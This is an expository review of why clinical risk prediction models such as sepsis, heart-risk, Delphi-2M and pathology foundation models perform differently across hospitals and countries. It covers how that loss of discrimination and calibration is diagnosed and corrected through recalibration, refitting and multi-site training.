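The 2025 review by Rockenschaub and colleagues shows that these falls are typical. Of the 84 intensive care studies with an outside test, 82 reported an AUC for both the original hospital and the new one. The average fall was 0.037 (0.027 to 0.052), calculated with a method that gives extreme results little weight. The typical fall was somewhat larger, since about half the studies had a fall of more than 0.05. The largest fall was 0.391.

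In 5.5% of cases the AUC rose by more than 0.05, and the largest rise was 0.140. A model shouldn't perform much better on new patients, so Rockenschaub and colleagues take such rises as a sign that the two groups of patients differed, for example because the new hospital's patients were easier to rank by risk. They suggest also training a model on the new hospital's data to estimate how well any model could do there.

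The average fall says less about crossing borders than it seems to. Most of the outside tests rely on the two public American databases mentioned earlier, MIMIC and eICU:

- 77 of the 84 studies used at least one American dataset.
- 67 used MIMIC, which comes from a single hospital.
- 36 used no data except MIMIC and eICU, so their "external" test was American from start to finish.

Fifteen studies used European data and another 15 used Chinese data. The review lists no African or Latin American country. Many of the tests moved a model from one American database to another, so the fall of 0.037 may well understate the fall when a model moves to another country. Rockenschaub and colleagues point out that models whose builders never ran an outside test could also do worse than the 84, because a team that plans such a test has a reason to build a model that will pass it.

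The review also describes a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, in which the AUCs fell only mildly at a hospital that had supplied no training data. But the organisers also scored the models on whether their warnings came at a useful time, and by that score that hospital would have been better off with no predictions.

### Delphi-2M, from British volunteers to Danish records

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents Delphi-2M, a model that estimates the rates of more than 1,000 diseases at once. Its developers adapted it from GPT-2, an early language model that predicts the next word in a text. Delphi-2M instead predicts a person's next diagnosis and when it will come. Shmatko and colleagues trained it on the past diagnoses, sex, weight, smoking and drinking of 402,799 UK Biobank participants, then ran it unchanged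 on the records of 1.93 million Danes.

The average AUC across diseases was 0.67 in Denmark. The comparable British figure is 0.69, for predictions made at least a year ahead. Another British figure, 0.76, is for predicting the next diagnosis whenever it comes, which is easier because one diagnosis often follows another within weeks. Comparing the Danish result with 0.76 would make the drop in performance look much larger than it was.

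These AUCs are lower than those of many single-disease models partly because the team compared people of the same sex and similar age. Age alone predicts most diseases well, and this method excludes its contribution from the AUC.

A fall of 0.02 is small, especially as the Danish records lacked data on weight, smoking and drinking, so the team had to leave those inputs blank. Diseases that were easier to predict in Britain also tended to be easier in Denmark, with a correlation of 0.76. But Denmark is not a demanding test, since both countries are rich and have public health systems that cover everyone. The AUCs' standard deviation of 0.09 describes differences between diseases, not between places.

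The larger gap is in the evidence on calibration. Shmatko and colleagues present the ability to estimate actual disease rates as a main advantage of Delphi-2M over an ordinary language model, and they show that its rates match the observed ones in Britain. But the Danish results they highlight are AUCs, which don't measure whether predicted rates match observed ones.

The model's predicted rates for Denmark may be off in either direction. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and better off than the general population, so the model might predict too little disease for a whole country. But it also learned that people with one hospital diagnosis are far more likely to have others, partly because UK Biobank has hospital records for only some of its participants. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicts rates about ten times higher in people who already have a hospital record.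 The Danish diagnoses came from a hospital registry, so the model might predict too much disease there. An O/E ratio for each disease would show whether its predictions are too low or too high.

A general model can also predict a disease less well than a single blood test. Even in Britain, Delphi-2M predicted diabetes less well than HbA1c, which doctors already use to diagnose it.

### Heart risk equations in several countries

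The QRISK2 evaluation described earlier covered only British general practices. The QRISK developers built the newest version, QR4, on 9.98 million adults and tested it on another 6.79 million, all of them also in the United Kingdom.

OHDSI's *Temporal External Validation and External Validation* (2026), by Saelmans, Reps and colleagues, tests all four generations of QRISK in several countries. OHDSI is a research network that converts health records from many countries into one format, so a team can run the same code on each database. Comparing the four versions can show whether the updates that keep the model accurate in Britain also help in other countries.

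The largest multinational test of 2026 is *Multinational validation of the PREVENT and SCORE2 cardiovascular risk equations* (Neuen, Major and colleagues, 2026), which used data from 44 cohorts and 18 randomised trials. PREVENT is the American Heart Association's set of equations for people aged 30 to 79, and SCORE2 is a similar set used in Europe for people aged 40 and over. Both are regression models that predict risk from factors such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol. The PREVENT analysis covered 6.4 million people, of whom 293,737 had a heart attack, stroke, heart failure or another cardiovascular event over an average of about five years.

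Discrimination and calibration were similar for the two sets of equations and generally good in every region. This is much better than the Covid-19 models did, and it shows that a model can stay calibrated across countries. The equations were tested under easier conditions, though, because heart disease changes slowly, while Covid-19 was new and its treatment changed within months.

The results are also less detailed by region than the number of cohorts suggests. The team grouped the cohorts into North America, Europe, "Asia/other" and trials that covered several regions. As with the thrombosis model, a good average for a region could hide errors in opposite directions within it. NYU Langone's headline, *New Heart Disease Risk Prediction Tool Validated Globally*, is too strong because there are no separate results for Africa, Latin America or Asia. Several members of the team, including Sadiya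 Khan and Josef Coresh, also helped to build PREVENT, so a test by independent researchers would still be useful.

### How much is lost on the way

The scale used earlier for cardiology models, the share of above-chance discrimination that a model loses in an outside test, puts these results side by side:

| Model and outside test | Original C-index or AUC | Outside | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
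| 4C score, 6 cohorts | 0.79 | 0.80 | none |
| Delphi-2M, Denmark | 0.69 | 0.67 | 11% |
| Sepsis model of Moor and colleagues, other databases | 0.85 | 0.76 | 25% |
| Wang clinical model, 24 cohorts | 0.88 | 0.77 | 29% |
| Boston sepsis model, Berlin | 0.84 | 0.67 | 50% |

In the cardiology registry, the median loss was 17% even when the new patients were only distantly related to the original ones. Three of these five models lost more than that. But their starting points aren't equally reliable. The Wang model's 0.88 comes from the patients its developers trained it on, and it scored 0.83 in their own validation data. Measured from 0.83, its loss is 18%.

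More complex models don't seem to perform better on new data. Logistic regression was clearly worse than the neural network on the Boston data, but in Berlin it came close and sometimes did better. In a comparison across eleven databases from North America, Europe and Asia, logistic regression and boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, generally ranked patients better than deep learning did for lung cancer, dementia and bipolar disorder. Their advantage was clearest in databases not used for training.

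Calibration is harder to summarise because so few teams measure it at the new site. Moor and colleagues mainly report the AUC, the share of alarms that were correct and the warning time. Rockenschaub and colleagues list the measures that intensive care studies commonly report besides the AUC, such as sensitivity, specificity and accuracy, but none of these shows whether predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs.

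The Berlin researchers call their model reasonably calibrated, with Brier scores of 0.04 to 0.09. But they report first adjusting the predictions to fit other Berlin patients, so the scores are for a locally corrected model. A Brier score is also low whenever the event is rare. About 10% of the Berlin stays involved sepsis, and a rule that gave every patient a 10% risk would score 0.09.

Among the large evaluations here, only those of the Covid-19 models and the heart equations measured calibration abroad for models in their original form, and all of those models are regressions. There is no comparable evidence for the deep-learning models on whether about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome in another country.

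## Why does the same model perform differently from place to place?

A model's C-index can be lower at a new hospital even if its predictions are accurate there, because the patients may be more alike and so harder to rank. Other differences between hospitals affect calibration, or both calibration and the C-index. Several causes usually act together, but the table shows the effect of each one alone.

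| Cause | Discrimination | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Patients are more alike | falls | unchanged if the model is correct |
| Baseline risk is different | unchanged | predictions too high or too low for everyone |
| Predictors are weaker because of something unmeasured | falls | predictions too extreme |
| Instrument reads everyone too high or too low | hardly changes | predictions too high or too low for everyone |
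| Measurements contain more random error | falls | predictions too extreme |
| Endpoint is broader or narrower | may rise or fall | wrong number of events predicted |
| Follow-up is shorter | Harrell's C-index tends to rise | unchanged if the analysis allows for censoring |
| Doctors treat the high-risk patients | falls | predictions too high for those patients |

### A correct model in a more uniform group

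Suppose a model knows every patient's true risk, the event is rare, and the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ. The AUC is the chance that a random patient who has the event had a higher risk than a random patient who doesn't. It follows in three steps:

1. Patients with a higher risk have the event more often, in proportion to that risk. To get the curve for patients who have the event, multiply the original bell curve by e^x, where x is the log-risk. The result is a bell curve of the same width, centred on m + σ².
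2. Because the event is rare, the patients who don't have it are nearly the whole group, so their curve is still centred on m with standard deviation σ.
3. The difference in log-risk between one patient of each kind therefore has mean σ² and standard deviation σ√2. The chance that it is above zero is

AUC = Φ(σ² ÷ (σ√2)) = Φ(σ/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With σ = 1, a patient one standard deviation above the middle has 2.7 times the risk of a patient in the middle, and the AUC is 0.76. With σ = 0.6, the same comparison gives 1.8 times the risk, and the AUC is 0.66. The model is perfect in both groups, and nobody could build a better one from the same facts. It loses 0.10 because the second group contains fewer patients at very high or very low risk.

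Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, reached the same formula by assuming a bell curve in each of the two groups. In their simulations, it was very accurate up to an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. Among 9,298 heart attack patients in Ontario, the formula gave 0.855 for a model with more than 30 predictors, and the true figure was 0.853. It was less accurate for age alone, giving 0.790 when the true figure was 0.759, probably because age is further from a bell curve.

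Real cohorts differ enough for this to matter. In *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk*, Simonetto, Rospleszcz and colleagues (2022) used the formula to calculate σ from published C-indices for models that use the same traditional risk factors. They got 0.82 for a German population study and 1.10 for a study from Dallas. Riley and colleagues cite an analysis of another heart disease model, in which the C-index rose by about 0.05 for each five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages. A narrower case mix may also explain why the breast cancer recurrence test had lower C-indices in the cohorts where every woman had a gene test.

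A change in case mix alone doesn't harm the calibration of a model that predicts every patient's risk correctly. Few models do, though, and a different mix of patients can expose errors that used to cancel out. Among 1.1 million British women, the Framingham heart risk score predicted 1.03 times the observed number of events overall, but it predicted too many in women aged 40 to 64 and too few in those aged 70 to 74. It would overestimate risk in a clinic with mostly younger patients, even if the disease were no different there.

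### The same patients with fewer events

Two hospitals can have patients with identical ages, tumours and blood results but see different numbers of events. Riley and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in care and partly to screening, which finds disease earlier, so follow-up also starts earlier. If everyone's risk is lower by the same factor, the C-index stays the same but the O/E ratio falls.

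EuroSCORE, a risk score for heart surgery, became less well calibrated over time. Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the score predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the score predicted 7.6%, so the O/E ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.37. The C-index moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend. The gap between predicted and observed deaths widened because surgeons were operating on patients with higher predicted risks, while a smaller share of patients died.

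Baseline risk also differs between places. In their guidance for TRIPOD-Cluster, Debray and colleagues mention a much-tested American model of coronary heart disease that overestimates risk by amounts that vary substantially between settings. Calibration tends to worsen more than discrimination in new places, largely because a change in baseline risk harms calibration but leaves discrimination unchanged.

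### When a predictor loses its meaning

A model's weights also reflect the effects of factors it leaves out. Suppose a model uses age but not smoking, and in the training hospital older patients smoked more than younger ones. The weight for age then includes part of the harm from smoking. In a country where the young smoke as much as the old, age is a weaker predictor and the weight is too large.

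If every weight is too large, so that the score's true effect is only b times what the model assumes, the formula becomes Φ(bσ/√2) and the calibration slope is b. With σ = 1 and b = 0.6, the AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.66, as it did in the more uniform group, but this time the predictions are badly wrong. The calibration slope distinguishes the two situations, because it is 1 in the uniform group and 0.6 here, but the C-index is the same in both.

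Weights can also be wrong relative to each other, which makes the model rank patients in the wrong order. Riley and colleagues give the example of the Cambridge diabetes risk score, which was developed in British practices in mostly white areas. It discriminates less well than a later score developed in a more ethnically diverse set of practices. They also describe the Wells score for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, which was developed in hospital outpatients. Among patients it classed as low-risk, 3% had a clot in the original setting and 12% in primary care, where doctors select and define suspected cases differently.

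### Scanners, laboratories and the person filling in the form

Measurement error can be systematic or random. If a laboratory's instrument reads everyone too high by the same amount, the whole cohort's predictions shift but the ranking of patients stays the same. Random error also changes the ranking. If random error whose standard deviation is half the score's is added to the score of the perfect model with σ = 1, the AUC falls only from 0.76 to 0.74, but the calibration slope falls to 0.8.

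Less intuitively, a model can also perform worse at a hospital that measures more carefully. If the training data were noisy, the model learned small weights to suit them. With more precise measurements, those weights are too small and the predictions fall in too narrow a range. Van Calster and colleagues warn of this kind of effect.

Some inputs depend on who records them. In a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals noted whether each patient used hormonal therapy. The share recorded as users ranged from roughly 0% to 20% across clinicians, and a later survey found that they disagreed about what counted. In another study, eight radiologists used the same 100 scans to estimate the risk that liver cancer had invaded small blood vessels, and their AUCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.74. A model that takes such judgements as inputs will vary with the reader, even within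 one hospital.

Images carry a further risk because the equipment can be related to the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues cite a deep-learning model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with a C-index of 0.78. The C-index fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture patients with others of similar age, sex, weight and pain, and to 0.52, about the same as guessing, when they also matched on the scanner and how urgently the doctor had ordered the scan. The model's apparent performance came mostly from facts about the patient and the hospital's routine, which will be different elsewhere.

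### Recognising the hospital from the slide

Laboratories fix tissue in different ways, stain it with different dyes for different lengths of time, and scan the slides on different machines. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, tested whether a network could tell which hospital had sent a slide to TCGA. Across six cancers, the AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998. Standardising the colours lowered it, but the average stayed above 0.85 with every method they tried. A network given only the patients' clinical details scored 0.623, so most of the site signature comes from technical differences rather than differences between patients.

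They then trained models to predict facts about the patients and tested them in two ways, once with each hospital's slides spread across the training and test sets, and once with each hospital's slides all in one set or the other. For three-year progression-free survival in one type of lung cancer, the AUC was 0.589 with the hospitals mixed and 0.485 with them kept apart. In head and neck cancer it fell from 0.614 to 0.548. Of 56 features that had seemed predictable, 20 no longer were when the hospitals were kept apart. The models still did well on tumour grade and subtype, which pathologists judge by eye. A later study, *Biased data, biased AI*, found that even a network trained on photographs of everyday objects could tell with 70% accuracy which of more than 140 hospitals had submitted a slide.

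Newer foundation models, large pretrained networks like Kestrel, are still affected by which medical centre an image comes from. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on 2,000 small images covering five cancers and five centres. Using the output of one model, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the centre correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer 83% of the time. Only one of the ten, Virchow2, grouped images more by cancer than by centre, and only slightly. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, found that these models are also affected by which scanner produced the image.

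*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far, covering 20 models and 20,400 image tiles, some with tumour and some without. For each tile, the test checked whether the model's output was closer to its output for similar tissue from another centre or for different tissue from the same centre. In a robust model, the similar tissue should be closer. The share of tiles that failed ranged from 9% for the best model to 99% for the worst. Failure was less common on two other sets of tiles, but every model had some tiles for which the centre mattered more than the tissue. The centre could be identified from the outputs of all 20 models with an accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00. A network trained on ordinary photographs also scored 0.91, so the images themselves contain information about the centre.

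Recognising the hospital does no harm by itself, but a model that does so can take the shortcut described earlier and rank patients by hospital. The shortcut may also distort calibration at a new hospital. If the new slides resemble those from a training hospital with many recurrences, the model may predict too high a risk for everyone. Grisi and colleagues found that models with better margins lost less accuracy when the training data contained such a shortcut.

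It is less certain how much this affects survival predictions. *HERO* (2026) notes that robustness is usually tested on single tiles, and that whole-slide tests on real prognostic tasks across institutions are still missing. Grisi and colleagues included four whole-slide models, but tested them on prostate biopsies and not on predicting survival. Kestrel, the network behind the breast cancer recurrence test, was not among the 20 models they studied. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) still describes the sensitivity as persistent, citing tests across 34 medical centres.

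### What counts as an event

Even with perfect inputs, a model can perform differently at two hospitals if they record the outcome differently. Van Calster and colleagues mention a review of 27 studies of models for delirium, sudden confusion that is common in hospital. Some teams examined patients more than once a day, others relied on ward nurses' observations, and others read the notes afterwards. The recorded rate of delirium varied widely as a result, and any model's O/E ratio would vary with it.

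Careless recording of events also lowers the C-index. Suppose the true AUC is 0.76 and a fifth of the recorded events never happened, with the errors scattered at random. The model does no better than chance on the false events, so the measured AUC is 0.8 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.71. Errors this common are plausible. When seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays, chosen so that a deep-learning model labelled half of them positive, all seven agreed on only 52.

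Short follow-up can make a model look better instead, because it raises Harrell's C-index, as the simulations of censoring showed.

### Treatment that makes a good model look bad

Treatment that everyone receives lowers the baseline risk and affects only calibration, but treatment aimed at high-risk patients also lowers the C-index, as it may have done for the gene test in breast cancer. In the invented cohort of 400 from earlier, model A correctly predicts 5, 10, 20 and 40 events in four groups of 100. If doctors trust the model and give the highest-risk group a drug that halves the risk, that group has 20 events instead of 40. The O/E ratio then falls from 1 to 0.73 and the AUC from 0.74 to 0.64.

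Treatment can change the outcome a model predicts, so two countries with different treatment habits can get different results from the same correct model. A hospital already using the model is a poor place to test it, because the predictions may influence treatment there. Van Calster and colleagues call the effect of treatment a particularly difficult problem, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the treated patients without the drug.

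### How well should the model do here?

To separate case mix from real errors, researchers can calculate the model-based C-index, which is the C-index the model would have in the new cohort if all its predicted risks were right. They simulate an outcome for each patient using the predicted risk as its probability, repeat this at least 100 times per patient, and calculate the C-index from the simulated outcomes. The calculation requires no real outcomes, so a hospital could do it with its own patients' data before following anyone up.

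The gap between the original C-index and the model-based one is due to case mix. The gap between the model-based and the observed one is due to errors in the model. Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, did this on a large scale, with 158 tests of 104 models on patients from clinical trials. The median C-index was 0.76 in the original data and 0.64 in the trials, and the model-based figure was 0.68. Clinicians also graded how closely each trial's patients resembled the original ones:

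| Median | Related patients (57 tests) | Distantly related patients (101 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| C-index in the original data | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Model-based C-index | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Observed C-index | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Loss of above-chance discrimination | 30% | 55% |
| Calibration slope | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The model-based figures are nearly the same in both columns. Distantly related patients were about as hard to rank as related ones, so the models did worse on them mainly because the predictions were less accurate.

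Gulati and colleagues attribute about half of the overall fall to narrower case mix. The medians suggest two thirds (0.08 of 0.12), but medians need not add up, and some of the 158 tests lacked an original C-index. Van Calster and colleagues, citing the same study, put the share at one third. They appear to have read the gap between 0.64 and 0.68 as the effect of case mix, but under Gulati's definition it is the effect of the model's errors. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, a study of brain haemorrhage, also describes that gap as due to case mix.

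The losses are much larger than the median of 17% that Wessler and colleagues found in published tests on distantly related patients. Strict entry rules make trial patients more alike, and Gulati's team ran every test itself, so unpublished failures could not bias its results. The trials are also old, so changes in treatment may explain some of the calibration errors.

Because of those errors, some models did worse than treating everyone or treating no one, whichever was better. Among the 132 tests with enough information, this was true of 8% of the models when the treatment threshold equalled the average risk, 55% when it was half the average risk, and 44% when it was twice the average risk.

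### Refitting the model in the new data

An observed C-index below the model-based one shows that something in the model is wrong. To find out what, researchers can refit the model with the same predictors but new weights estimated from the new patients. If the C-index recovers, the old weights were out of proportion for these patients; otherwise, the predictors themselves are less informative in this cohort.

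Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, built a model on one trial of patients with brain injuries and ran it on 14 other studies. It predicts death within six months from age, the response of the pupils and a score for movement. In the original trial, the C-index was 0.71 and the standard deviation of the patients' scores was 0.80. Three of the 14 studies show how differently the same kind of result can arise:

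| Study | Spread of scores | Model-based C-index | Observed | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| HIT II | 1.10 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| APOE | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

SLIN and HIT II have almost the same observed C-index, but for different reasons. In SLIN, the model had hardly any trouble, and the C-index mostly reflects a more uniform group of patients. In HIT II, the patients were more varied than in the original trial, so the model should have done better, but it did worse. New weights recover about half of the shortfall, and the rest suggests that the three predictors predict death less well in that study. In APOE, they predict death much better than the model's weights imply.

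The formula Φ(σ/√2) reproduces the model-based figures to within about 0.01, even though death is not rare in these patients. An unchanged C-index can also mislead. Nieboer and colleagues simulated a cohort in which the patients were 1.5 times as varied and the predictor was two thirds as strong. The observed C-index was 0.92, the same as in the original data, while the model-based one was 0.96. They were testing a proposed shortcut that uses a single p-value to judge whether the new cohort differs from the old. The shortcut missed this case almost every time, but it indicated a problem for SLIN, where the model was sound.

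The model-based C-index assumes the model's own predictions are correct, so it is too high for an overfitted model with extreme predictions. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* describes a version that first recalibrates the predictions to the new data.

### Can a computer tell the two cohorts apart?

Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues suggest measuring how much the patients in the development and validation cohorts differ (*A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, 2015). Researchers combine the two cohorts and fit a membership model, which predicts which cohort each patient came from using the original predictors and the outcome. If its C-index is near 0.5, the cohorts are practically the same, and the test shows little about how the prognostic model performs on new kinds of patients.

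They tried this with a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, built on 1,295 patients from primary care:

| Cohort | Had a clot | Membership C-index | C-index of the thrombosis model | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, primary care | 22% | – | 0.79 | – |
| 1, primary care | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 | too high |
| 2, primary care | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 | about right |
| 3, hospital | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 | too low |

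The patients in cohort 1 had nearly the same recorded characteristics as those in the original cohort, but the model had its worst C-index there. They also had fewer clots, which suggests a different baseline risk. Cohorts 2 and 3 were clearly different from the original, and their scores were more spread out, so a higher C-index was to be expected. In cohort 3 the predictions were still too low, and the team suspected that the model lacked an important predictor.

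The membership model can detect only differences in the variables it includes. It also needs individual records from both cohorts, which may not be allowed to cross a border, so the team asks model developers to publish the mean and standard deviation of their model's scores. Others can then at least compare the spread.

### Looking for a pattern across cohorts

With many cohorts, researchers can use meta-regression, which fits a line through the cohorts' results to see whether performance changes with a feature such as average age. Riley and colleagues did this for QRISK2 in 364 general practices and found that the C-index fell as patients' average age and the share of smokers rose. Older patients who smoke may be more alike in risk, or the predictors may be weaker in them. Meta-regression can't distinguish between these explanations, and Riley and colleagues left the question to further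 research.

A handful of cohorts is too few for a meta-regression to explain why the C-index varies, because each cohort is one data point, however many patients it has. With five cohorts, the correlation between a feature and the C-index has to exceed 0.88 to reach significance at the usual 5% level, so the analysis will almost always miss a real but moderate effect. A team that tests ten features unrelated to performance also has about a 40% chance that at least one will reach significance by luck, which is why Riley and colleagues want researchers to name the possible causes in advance.

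Cohorts also differ in several ways at once. In the evaluation of the breast cancer recurrence test, Basel was the only cohort outside the United States, so any difference in its results could equally be due to the country, laboratory, scanner or treatment guidelines. The test's five C-indices also vary barely more than expected by chance, so a meta-regression would have almost no variation to explain. Model-based C-indices and refitting can be more useful here because they work within a single cohort, but refitting needs many events, which the smaller breast cancer cohorts lack.

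## What can make a model work in a new clinic?

When a model predicts badly for a clinic's patients, the clinic can use their outcomes to correct it instead of discarding it, sometimes by changing a single number. Changing more of the model requires more outcomes, so it helps to look for the smallest change that works.

### Five remedies, from lightest to heaviest

1. Adjust the baseline, which moves everyone's predicted risk up or down together.
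2. Adjust the baseline and the slope, which also spreads the predictions out or pulls them in.
3. Refit some parts, such as the weight of a predictor that the local laboratory measures differently.
4. Retune the whole model, starting from its existing weights and training further on local patients.
5. Retrain from scratch on local patients.

Statisticians call the first two recalibration. For a yes/no outcome, both use one formula:

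log-odds(new risk) = a + b × log-odds(old risk)

The odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.25. Researchers estimate a and b with a logistic regression on local patients. To adjust only the baseline, they fix b at 1.

Model B from the invented cohort of 400, which doubled everyone's risk, shows what each step does:

| Events observed | Model B predicts | Baseline adjusted | Baseline and slope adjusted |
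|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 10% | 3% | 6% |
| 10 of 100 | 20% | 6% | 10% |
| 20 of 100 | 40% | 15% | 18% |
| 40 of 100 | 80% | 51% | 41% |
| O/E ratio | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Adjusting the baseline (a = −1.34) corrects the O/E ratio, but it leaves the predictions too low for three groups and too high for the fourth. A doctor who treats patients with a predicted risk of at least 45% would still treat the fourth group, whose true risk is 40%. Adjusting the slope as well (a = −1.27, b = 0.66) brings every group's prediction within three percentage points of its observed rate. The AUC stays the same because neither adjustment changes how the model ranks patients.

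For a survival model, the clinic replaces the baseline figure. The Rotterdam model predicted an average risk of about 40% in the German trial, where cancer came back in 51% of the women. By a rough calculation, changing the model's baseline figure from 0.507 to about 0.38 would close that gap. The predicted risk for the woman at 53% would rise to about 66%, and the C-index would stay at 0.67.

Only the three heavier remedies can improve the ranking. For example, new weights raised the C-index from 0.69 to 0.73 in one of the brain injury studies described earlier.

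### How many local events each remedy needs

The baseline is a single number, so estimating it takes the least data. When events are rare, the standard error of the logarithm of the observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio is about 1 ÷ √(events). With 95% confidence, a clinic with 25 events can estimate its baseline to within about 40%, and one with 100 events to within about 20%.

Estimating the slope takes more data. In the Covid-19 calculation described earlier, 408 events gave an interval of 0.15 either side of the estimate. With 100 events it would be about 0.3 either side, so a true slope of 0.8 could be estimated as 0.5 or 1.1, and adjusting the model to that estimate could make its predictions worse.

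An old rule of thumb for refitting a model is to have at least ten events per weight, or 80 for a model with eight weights. *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (2026) cites a newer method from Riley, Collins and colleagues, which bases the sample size for developing or updating a model on how precise each patient's predicted risk has to be.

A clinic with too few events for a full refit can let the weights move only part of the way. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, choose the new weights that minimise

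local prediction error + α × (sum of squared differences between new and old weights)

A large α keeps the weights close to the old ones, and a small α lets them fit the local data more closely. They pick α by cross-validation on the local patients. For models made of decision trees, they keep each tree's splitting rules and update only the values at the ends of its branches.

Retraining from scratch takes far more data. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, found that a hospital's own model became competitive with one trained at other hospitals after training on about 3,000 intensive care stays. About 8% of their patients died in hospital, so 3,000 stays would include about 240 deaths.

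### Borrowing another country's baseline

A clinic with no outcome data of its own might borrow a baseline from somewhere similar. Snell, Hua and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data*, using a model that predicts death after breast cancer. They had records of 7,435 women in eight countries, of whom 2,043 died. For each country, they built the model on the other seven, then tried three baselines in that country.

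| Source of the baseline | C-index (prediction interval) | Calibration slope (prediction interval) | Chance of good performance in a new country |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new country's own patients | 0.71 (0.66–0.77) | 1.00 (0.93–1.08) | 67% |
| Average of the other countries | 0.71 (0.66–0.76) | 0.99 (0.41–1.58) | 22% |
| Nearest other country | 0.71 (0.65–0.77) | 0.96 (0.15–1.78) | 15% |

"Good" means a C-index of at least 0.7 and a slope between 0.9 and 1.1. This slope compares predicted and observed event rates over time, so, unlike the slope defined earlier, it also changes when the baseline is wrong.

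The C-index hardly depends on the baseline, but calibration depends on it heavily. The nearest country was the worst source for the baseline, so it is risky for a hospital to copy its neighbour's. Much of the poor performance came from one country where the death rate changed differently over time. Leaving that country out of the whole analysis raised the chance of good performance with an average baseline from 22% to 32%.

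Recalibration could hardly raise the 67% any further. The model's average C-index is 0.71, so its chance of passing 0.7 in a new country is only about 68%, and changing the baseline can't improve that. The 67% is also slightly too high, because Snell and colleagues estimated each country's baseline from the same women on whom they tested it, whereas a clinic has to estimate the baseline from past patients and use it for future ones.

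Recalibration helped less with a three-predictor model of deep vein thrombosis that the team tested in 12 studies. With a local baseline, the model should predict only 5% to 14% too many clots in a new population, a far narrower range than with an average baseline. But its chance of performing well was still only 3%, because its C-index averaged 0.69 and its slope varied widely.

### Does training on several hospitals help?

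Developers can also try to make a model work better in new clinics before it is used outside the hospitals where it was developed. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues tested this in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). They trained neural networks to predict death, kidney injury and sepsis, using 334,812 intensive care stays from one Dutch, one Swiss and two American databases.

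Networks trained on one database lost up to 0.21 of AUC on another, with the largest drop in a kidney injury model trained in Amsterdam and tested in the United States. Networks trained on three databases and tested on the fourth did roughly as well as the best single-database network. This helps a new hospital, which can't know in advance which single database would suit it best. But the networks trained on three databases often overestimated risk, so they still needed recalibration.

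The team also tried five training algorithms designed to favour patterns that hold in every hospital. None consistently beat ordinary training. One raised the AUC for kidney injury on the Swiss data from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it on the other three databases by 0.05 to 0.15. Because its effect varied this much between databases, the method is of little use to a hospital that can't test it first.

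Newer work has found modest gains from simpler methods. Londschien and colleagues assembled nine intensive care databases with about 400,000 patients from the United States, Europe and China. They trained models with a penalty that discourages predictions from being too high on average in one database and too low in another. The penalty cut squared error by around 1% for several new databases and by about 3% for a Chinese children's hospital, the least similar of the nine. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) reports that giving each training hospital its own baseline in a model for length of stay lowered squared error at unseen hospitals by 5%. Both versions of the model used the same patients, so the gain came from how the model treated differences between hospitals. However, the training pool was small, and the team had chosen unusually varied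 hospitals to test on.

### More hospitals, or just more patients?

Most of these experiments can't separate the effect of more varied hospitals from the effect of more patients, because adding a hospital also adds its patients. In the 2023 experiment, models trained on the large American databases tended to work best elsewhere. One of those databases covers 208 hospitals and the other covers one, so neither explanation fits the result well. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) lists the separate effect of more varied hospitals as a question for future research. A clean test would keep the number of patients fixed and draw them from one hospital, then four, then twenty.

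Some of the answer follows from the random-effects model. Suppose the right weight for a predictor varies between hospitals with standard deviation τ. A model trained on many patients from each of K hospitals learns the average of K weights, which differs from the overall average with variance τ²/K. The new clinic's own weight differs from it with variance τ². The variance of the mismatch is therefore

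τ² × (1 + 1/K)

The mismatch between the model's weight and the new clinic's is 2τ² with one training hospital, 1.25τ² with four and 1.05τ² with twenty. Adding patients from the same hospitals doesn't reduce it. Adding more hospitals does, though most of the benefit comes from the first few. The mismatch never falls below τ², because learning the new clinic's weight requires data from that clinic.

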